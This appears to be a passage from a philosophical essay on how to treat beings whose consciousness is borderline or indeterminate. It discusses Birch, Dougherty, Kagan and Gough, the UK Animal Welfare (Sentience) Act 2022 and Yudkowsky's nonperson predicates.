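Birch's main objection to the third and fourth principles starts from an imaginary species of bird that has evolved a human-level ability to reflect on its own experiences and on ethics. These birds form a concept like ours by attending to their own states, and we can call what it refers to "consciousness\*". If type-B materialism is true, nothing settles whether the birds' concept refers to the function that birds and humans share or to the neural mechanism behind that function in birds.

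Humans lack the bird's mechanism, so the bird concludes that it is indeterminate whether humans are conscious\*. Suppose it can treat either one injured bird or two injured humans, and each patient would gain 10. With a multiplier of 3, the injured bird's gain counts as 30 and the humans' combined gain as 20, so the bird treats its own kind. A human using the same principle would treat one human rather than two birds. Under the first principle, the bird could even treat humans as feeling nothing, as long as it did so consistently.

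Birch calls this kind of reasoning chauvinism, because both species give extra weight to beings that share their own neural mechanism. The two species don't contradict each other, since "conscious" and "conscious\*" are different concepts, but that doesn't make the reasoning more acceptable. If we wouldn't accept the bird's argument as a good reason to leave humans in pain, it is hard to see why birds should accept ours.

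The defender could instead compare the extra weight to partiality. People put their own children first without thinking that other children's pain is less real. But then a special relationship would justify the extra weight, not the difference between clear and borderline cases. That justification would need a separate defence, and it wouldn't explain why a human should put dogs before trout.

Only the second principle avoids the objection, because it would require the bird to treat humans as fully conscious. Birch concludes that if type-B materialism is true and consciousness has the moral importance we think it has, we must either ignore the difference between clear and indeterminate cases or accept a kind of chauvinism.

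### Whether the objection reaches ordinary vagueness

Birch allows that the third and fourth principles might work for mild indeterminacy, where an animal is partway between having and lacking what consciousness requires. Suppose "conscious" and "conscious\*" both refer to the shared function, and the only vagueness is about how much of it is enough. Then the bird and the human will agree that birds, dogs and humans are clear cases and that animal 450 is borderline, so neither can use the multiplier to discount the other. They give animal 450 less weight because it has less of the function they share, whatever their brains are made of.

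The objection might still arise with a different imaginary creature, one that has a workspace far larger than ours and forms its concept of experience from its own case. Humans might then be borderline cases of what it calls consciousness, just as animal 450 is of what we call consciousness. So the objection can apply to mild vagueness if each species uses its own case as the standard. But it is weaker there, because humans and the creature could still discover that their concepts refer to the same natural property, and they would then share a standard. There would be no such discovery for a human and the bird to make, even if they knew everything about each other's brains.

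The argument against the second principle is also weaker in radical cases. On every sharpening of the human word, treating one dog is at least as good as treating one trout. But the bird's word has a possible meaning on which birds qualify and dogs don't, so humans and birds would not agree on any comparison between a dog and a bird. They would agree when comparing one animal like number 450 with one clearly conscious animal.

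An agent could therefore use a multiplier for animals like number 450 and give equal weight to animals like trout, which may have plenty of the function and lack only the mammalian mechanism. This would let her avoid both dominated acts in mild cases and chauvinism in radical ones. But some animals combine the two kinds of indeterminacy. A snail, for example, might have very little of the function and no mammalian mechanism, and she would have to work out how much of the doubt about it comes from each.

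### Tests that only rule beings out

To use the third or fourth principle, an agent must know which animals are clearly conscious. A one-sided test requires less knowledge, because it identifies only beings that clearly lack the status in question.

Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) addresses a problem in the design of artificial intelligence. An AI system trying to predict what people do might build models of them so detailed that the models were themselves people. It might create and discard trillions of these models in its search for an accurate one, and discarding each one would kill a person. Yudkowsky proposed screening the models with a "nonperson predicate", a test that outputs 1 for every person and either 0 or 1 for anything else. A model that gets a 0 is therefore not a person, while one that gets a 1 may or may not be.

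Designers could use several tests together and clear a model as soon as any of them outputs 0. Yudkowsky hoped that a quick test would clear most models, so that the system would need more specific tests only when modelling actual people. He admitted that he had no nontrivial test. A test that always outputs 1 would never clear a person by mistake, but it is trivial because it clears no models at all.

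His definition doesn't cover borderline people, and one reader asked in the comments whether it assumed that personhood is all-or-nothing. We can adapt it by requiring that a test clear a being only if every sharpening excludes that being. In the row of animals, such a test for consciousness may clear only the first 400, but it doesn't have to clear all of them. A test that cleared only the first 300 would miss a hundred animals that clearly feel nothing, but it would never clear a borderline one. We could use it without saying where the borderline stretch begins, let alone where to draw a boundary within it.

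If such a test is correct, a scientist who experiments only on the animals it clears will not hurt any conscious or borderline animal. But whether the test is correct depends on the theory behind it. Godfrey-Smith thinks nervous systems are part of what explains felt experience, so clearing everything without neurons looks safe to him. Sebo also thinks that plants and sponges feel nothing, but he gives a small probability to the view that they feel something. Yudkowsky pointed out that designers wouldn't need a full theory of consciousness, only enough of one to know when it is absent. He suspected that in practice nobody could stop at a partial theory.

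One-sided tests largely avoid the problem of the reflective bird. A cautious human would clear only animals that lack both the shared function and the mammalian mechanism, and the bird would clear only those that lack both the function and its own mechanism. Since each mechanism normally carries out the function, an animal without the function will normally have neither mechanism, and the two tests will clear the same animals. Lab-grown tissue may be an exception. Godfrey-Smith describes clumps of nerve cells that show some of the large-scale rhythms of a human brain, though they have no senses and control no body. A test for the function alone might clear them too quickly.

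The more harmless cases a one-sided test fails to clear, the greater the burden it imposes. Yudkowsky's system could run only models that a test had cleared, so it would lose many useful ones that weren't people. He agreed with a commenter that the system might still reason abstractly about an uncleared model without running it. For animals, treating every uncleared species as sentient would be close to presuming every animal sentient until someone proves otherwise, a proposal Birch rejected in 2017. He objected that research could hardly ever provide such proof, and that the presumption would cover the nematode worms and fruit flies used in much biomedical research.

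A one-sided test can't help the agent with the single treatment, because it would clear none of her three animals. It could help a clinic with a hundred doses and a thousand injured animals. Suppose 50 are clearly conscious, 50 are borderline and the other 900 definitely feel nothing, but no test has cleared them. If the clinic treats every uncleared animal as conscious and chooses at random, only about 5 of the clearly conscious animals will get a dose. If it gives the clearly conscious animals absolute priority, all 50 will get one, but the remaining 50 doses will be distributed at random among the other 950 animals, and only about 3 of the borderline animals will get one. If a test cleared the 900, there would be enough doses for every clearly conscious animal and every borderline one.

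## Settling borderline status by decision

If nothing settles whether animal 450 is conscious, perhaps people can settle it by decision, as they do with many other vague matters, such as the voting age. Such a decision may change what people owe to one another, even though it can't reveal an existing boundary. It is much less clear that the decision can change what they owe to a borderline animal.

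### Promises and waivers

In *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, Dougherty (2016) imagines a neighbourhood with no rules about noisy parties. Loud music is clearly fine at 8 pm and clearly wrong at 3 am, but it doesn't become wrong at any exact moment. A party that stays loud until 11:30 pm is a borderline case. Dougherty thinks this is a problem even for people who are trying to behave well. The host can't justify her choice to the neighbours, because the reasons don't favour either option. Afterwards, neither full guilt nor a clear conscience seems appropriate, and the neighbours don't know whether to resent her.

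The neighbours can solve the problem because people have some control over their own obligations and claims. They can take on obligations by promising and release others from obligations by waiving claims. Suppose the residents' association unanimously agrees that parties may be loud until midnight but no later. The residents have then waived any claim to quiet before midnight, so the 11:30 party is definitely permissible. They have also promised to be quiet after midnight, so a party that is still loud at 12:15 is definitely wrong, even if it would have been a borderline case before the agreement.

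The neighbours can also waive their claims without holding a meeting. Suppose Jones arbitrarily ends her party at midnight, Smith copies her the next week, and soon everyone does it. If the neighbours merely put up with this and still half resent the hosts, Dougherty thinks it remains indeterminate whether the parties are permissible. But if they all come to accept midnight as the normal time to stop, and everyone knows this, they have waived their claims just as they would have by voting.

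Dougherty places several limits on this method. It settles the matter only within the community that accepts the convention. An unjust convention may settle nothing, because people who have learned to defer to their oppressors haven't validly waived their claims against them. A majority also can't waive a minority's claims unless the minority has accepted majority rule or stayed silent when it could easily have objected.

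### Beings that cannot agree

The neighbours could make the late party permissible because the only claims against it were theirs. Dougherty contrasts this with ending the life of a fetus that is a borderline case of a person. The fetus's possible claim to life isn't anyone else's to waive, so no agreement among other people can make the act definitely permissible. They can only make morality stricter, by promising one another not to end a fetus's life after a certain stage. Dougherty thinks this would sacrifice too much, because the freedom to have an abortion is valuable to many women. A community could also promise not to punish anyone for the act, but it would still be indeterminate whether the act was wrong.

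Animal 450 is in the same position as the fetus. Even if scientists agree among themselves that they may injure such animals, Animal 450 may still have a claim against them. Appointing a guardian doesn't obviously help. A guardian can accept a painful operation on a child's behalf because the child benefits, but the experiment would benefit others.

The scientists could instead promise one another not to injure such animals, which would make the experiments definitely wrong. But they would owe this duty to one another and could all release one another from it a year later. The promise therefore wouldn't give the animals moral status, just as Kant's reason for opposing cruelty didn't give it to dogs.

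The agent with the single treatment can't choose a stricter rule, because either choice could leave an animal in pain untreated. Suppose she promises her colleagues that she will always treat the larger group, which here is the borderline pair. If the pair feel nothing, keeping the promise denies treatment to an animal in pain that never gave up its claim. If she instead promises to put clearly conscious animals first, the pair may still have a claim. A promise might decide a choice that was otherwise open, but it can't remove the claims of animals that took no part in it.

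### A few levels that people can use

Kagan justifies drawing lines without relying on anyone's consent. He suggests judging moral rules by how well they would work for people with the knowledge and motivation that people really have, an approach he calls practical realism. A continuous scale of moral status would then be a poor rule, because few of us could say whether an animal belongs at 0.37 or 0.38. He guesses that the best rules would recognise about half a dozen levels, and offers these groups as an illustration:

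- persons
- the animals closest to being persons, such as dolphins, whales, squid and great apes
- dogs, pigs and parrots
- rabbits, cows and squirrels
- other birds, fish and reptiles
- insects and spiders

We would normally assign an animal a status based on its species or some broader group, since nobody can investigate the mind of every animal they meet. We would make exceptions only in obvious cases. If a miraculous vitamin turned a golden retriever into a poet, for example, the dog would have the status of a person. Kagan compares this approach to a rule against harming innocent people. We do better to follow that rule than to calculate afresh each time, but we may break it when an enormous amount of good is at stake.

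On this approach, animals matter because of their capacities, and levels of moral status are categories that help people act on that fact. A line between squirrels and fish only has to work better than the alternatives, so nobody needs to find a natural boundary there. If two sets of levels would work equally well, a society could pick either, as it picks a side of the road to drive on. But unlike drivers, who lose nothing either way, an animal near a boundary may lose a great deal if the line is drawn above it.

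Kagan argues for few levels mainly because we would make more mistakes with many. This is likely, but the mistakes would also be smaller. If the levels are 0.1 apart, placing an animal one level too low reduces its moral weight by 0.1. If they are 0.2 apart, the same mistake reduces it by 0.2, so the wider levels reduce the total loss only if they more than halve the number of such mistakes. Kagan accepts that the right number of levels depends partly on facts such as how often we would make these mistakes, which nobody has yet established.

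The appeal to motivation is riskier. Kagan suggests that people may be unable to treat severely impaired humans as no better than animals with similar minds, and that the best rules might then give those humans a higher status. But the same reasoning could be used to argue that people can't bring themselves to stop eating meat, so the best rules must give pigs a lower status. Kagan would reject this use of his view, since he calls our treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions". To rule it out, he needs a way to distinguish what people can't do from what they would rather not do.

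### A line in law

People tolerate an arbitrary voting age partly because nearly everyone below it will eventually cross it, and every voter was once below it. A line between kinds of animals isn't fair in this way, because an excluded animal, such as a crab, can't cross it by growing older, and the legislators who draw it were never on the excluded side.

Britain has drawn such a line in its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act, which received Royal Assent on 28 April 2022, according to the *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022). The Act defines "animal" as any vertebrate other than a human, any cephalopod mollusc (such as an octopus) and any decapod crustacean (such as a crab). The UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill [HL]* (2021) had covered only vertebrates before Lord Benyon proposed an amendment in November 2021 to add the other two groups.

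The evidence came from a London School of Economics review sponsored by the environment department. According to the Animal Sentience Committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’*, the Act includes both groups because the review found strong scientific evidence that they are sentient.

Parliament decided which animals the government must consider, but not how much any of them counts. The official *Commentary on provisions of Act* explains that the listed animals are "considered to be sentient" for the purposes of the Act. A committee may then report on whether the government has paid "all due regard" to the ways a policy might harm their welfare, and a minister must respond within three months. But the animals' welfare doesn't take priority over other considerations.

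Ministers can extend the list to other invertebrates if both Houses of Parliament approve, but the Act gives them no power to remove a group. The rules are therefore easier to tighten than to loosen, as are promises about borderline beings.

### Experts find the candidates and citizens choose the precautions

*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch 2024) proposes a procedure for deciding how to treat animals, patients and artificial systems that may be sentient. *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch) recommends asking whether a being is a "sentience candidate", an "investigation priority" or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient. A being is a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if that evidence is rich enough for people to design and assess precautions. An investigation priority does not meet both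 conditions, but might after further research.

By this standard, the list in the British Act is too narrow because it leaves out adult insects, which Birch counts as candidates. It may also be too wide, because it covers every decapod, while Birch treats one suborder, which includes many prawns, only as an investigation priority.

Under Birch's proposal, experts would decide which beings are candidates. A panel of at least 150 citizens, selected at random to resemble the population, would then decide which precautions are proportionate. Birch gives this second decision to citizens because it involves weighing one kind of harm against another, and he doesn't think scientists or ethicists have special authority to do that. In March 2020, for example, British scientific advisers urged the government to close schools because of COVID-19, implicitly judging that protecting hospitals was worth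 the harm to children. Birch doesn't say they were wrong, but he thinks a small group of advisers shouldn't have made that judgement for everyone.

The organisers would publish a shortlist of options in advance, and outsiders could add to it. The panel could also bring in extra members to speak for affected groups, including animals. It would then discuss the options in groups of 10 to 25 and vote on four tests. Suppose the issue is restaurants that boil lobsters alive:

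1. *Permissibility in principle.* An option must be compatible with human rights and the panel's shared values. A rule that cooks must stun lobsters first would surely pass.
2. *Adequacy.* It must reduce the risk of suffering to an acceptable level, or as far as any permissible option can. Sending cooks a leaflet would probably fail.
3. *Reasonable necessity.* It must not impose more harm or cost than adequacy requires. If stunning is enough, a ban on eating lobster goes too far.
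4. *Consistency.* It must fit with how we handle similar risks, or the panel must be able to justify the difference. If the law requires people to stun fish, the panel would need a reason to exempt lobsters.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that everyone outside such a panel has to defer to its decision without hearing the reasons for it. Birch replies that elected representatives could still amend or reject the panel's recommendations. He also limits the panel to questions about precautions, where he thinks people share a starting point because almost everyone agrees that we shouldn't cause gratuitous suffering.

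Birch designed this procedure for uncertainty and disagreement, and he says in an interview with 80,000 Hours that we need frameworks for managing uncertainty rather than pretending we can resolve it. Part of the procedure doesn't work if everyone knows an animal is a borderline case. To apply the test of adequacy, experts tell the panel how likely each option is to prevent harm, using agreed phrases such as "highly likely" or "a remote chance". They couldn't do this for animal 450, because there is no hidden fact about its pain that they could be more or less sure of.

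The panel could still use the other tests, asking whether the cost of a painkiller for animal 450 is justifiable and whether giving one to animal 451 but not to animal 450 would be consistent. In practice, experts will rarely know whether an animal is borderline or just poorly understood, and either kind can be a candidate. The panel would then decide how people should treat the animal while leaving its moral status open.

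*Sentience and society*, a commentary on Birch's book, raises the concern that his framework doesn't fully account for the values already present in science. Under his own definition, for example, experts must make a moral judgement about which possibilities it would be "irresponsible to ignore". If they set a high standard, an animal may never reach the citizens' panel. Birch wants a low standard, but this too is a choice about which mistakes matter most.

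### Letting moral status help decide who is conscious

So far we have assumed that we first find out whether a being is conscious and then work out whether it has moral status. In *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status*, Gough (2024) partly reverses this order by arguing that moral status helps to determine which beings are conscious.

Gough's main example is the scientific dispute over fish pain. Both sides agree that injury puts fish in a state that changes their behaviour for a long time, and that fish will give something up for painkillers to relieve it. They disagree about how closely this state must resemble human pain to count as conscious. Some scientists say their criteria reflect the function of pain, which is to avoid damage. But giving something up for a painkiller does nothing to avoid damage and may even make damage harder to avoid. Gough thinks researchers look for this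 behaviour because it suggests that the state is bad for the fish. In his view, they are already choosing the similarities that matter morally, and should do so openly.

Moral facts could play this role in two ways. Gough borrows a distinction between the facts that make a particular thing a member of a category ("grounds") and the facts that set the requirements for membership ("anchors"). A pot is a teapot because of features such as its shape and heat resistance. The way people make tea explains why those features are required, but it isn't a feature of the pot. Similarly, a fish's own moral status might be part of what makes it conscious, or moral facts might only set the criteria for consciousness, which scientists could then apply without making moral judgements. Gough leaves both possibilities open.

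He considers several objections:

- *The view is counterintuitive.* He replies that whether a state is a democracy also seems to be purely a matter of its procedures, but is plausibly in part a moral question.
- *Zombies.* Since a zombie is our physical duplicate, it seems to lack our moral status *because* it isn't conscious. Gough thinks the story simply tells us not to empathise with the zombie. We can imagine withholding empathy from such a being, but this doesn't show that the being is possible.
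- *The passive perceiver.* This imaginary being has rich visual experiences but no feelings, goals or interests, so it seems to be conscious without having moral status. Gough replies that it has a kind of potential status, because any unpleasant state it came to have would matter directly. The same isn't true of an unconscious machine.
- *Consciousness may have little to do with morality.* Carruthers thinks a state is conscious when the mind also represents that state, and that an animal can suffer without this. Gough replies that a thermometer that keeps a record of its own readings also represents its own states, and it isn't conscious. Something more is necessary, and moral status could be part of it.

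The most serious objection is that consciousness seems to explain moral status. Pain, for example, seems bad because of how it feels. Gough replies that two facts can each be part of the explanation of the other. Even if that is coherent, it doesn't help anyone decide about animal 450. If each fact depends only on the other, it is equally consistent to say that the animal is conscious and has moral status or that it isn't and doesn't, and nothing favours either answer.

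Gough has a way out of the circle, because he doesn't think moral status always requires consciousness. He believes that people in comas have moral status, and that rainforests may have some kind of moral status because they have interests. We could therefore ask first whether animal 450 has interests, and use the answer to help decide whether it is conscious. But then we would know that it mattered for its own sake before we knew whether it felt anything. Singer couldn't accept this, because he thinks a being without feelings has no interests. Likewise, in the fish example, if only felt pain is bad for the fish, we can't decide whether it feels pain by asking whether its state is bad for it.

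Gough also suggests that moral concepts may have sharp boundaries, which consciousness could inherit. That is hard to accept for moral status, which looks as vague as the capacities that seem to confer it. Even if moral concepts are vague, he points out, many people feel that they are sharp, which might explain why they feel the same about consciousness. His view also doesn't let people choose who is conscious, because he denies that moral facts depend on what anyone believes.

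### How lines go wrong

The people who draw a line often benefit from where it goes. Dougherty suggests that this is why we would rather toss a coin than let someone make an arbitrary choice. Everyone can see that the coin is unbiased, but even the person choosing may doubt her own impartiality, since she might favour herself or overcompensate by favouring others. The risk of bias is greater with animals, because only humans draw the lines. The Animal Sentience Committee expects human interests, mainly economic ones, to influence any extension of the law. Birch's panels would reduce the influence of any one industry, but most of their members would presumably still eat meat.

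Lines also tend to stay where they are after the reasons for them have changed. The committee's report of January 2026 compares the definitions of "animal" in several British laws, including these four:

| Animal | Sentience Act 2022 | Animal Welfare Act 2006 | Scientific Procedures Act 1986 | Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Farmed trout | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
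| Octopus | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Crab | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bee | No | No | No | No |

(The last column follows the reading of the Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons.) A scientist can therefore perform a painful procedure on a crab without the licence or ethical review that the same procedure on an octopus would require, though the 2022 Act treats both as sentient. The committee recommends that the other laws refer to the 2022 definition, so that a single amendment could update them all. This would prevent outdated limits on which animals are covered from remaining in force because nobody revised them, but any mistake in the 2022 list would then apply in every other law too.

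People can also mistake a line they have drawn for a discovery. After a severe brain injury, some patients have cycles of sleep and waking but show no clear voluntary behaviour. Doctors have traditionally called this a "vegetative state" and contrasted it with a "minimally conscious state", which implies that vegetative patients aren't conscious at all. In 1994, an expert taskforce confidently declared that they couldn't feel pain. Birch describes Kate Bainbridge, whose doctors presumed she was unconscious and didn't explain her treatment to her. After recovering, she reported that she had been in pain and had tried to hold her breath to escape it. Birch told 80,000 Hours that specialists who reviewed diagnoses of this kind estimated that about 40% were wrong.

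Birch recommends phasing out the two categories in treatment and law, and giving pain relief to any patient who shows what would count as signs of pain in a conscious person. Doctors would then no longer need to decide which category a patient belongs to before treating the pain. Readers of the list in the 2022 Act could easily make a similar mistake by taking the absence of bees as a finding that they feel nothing.
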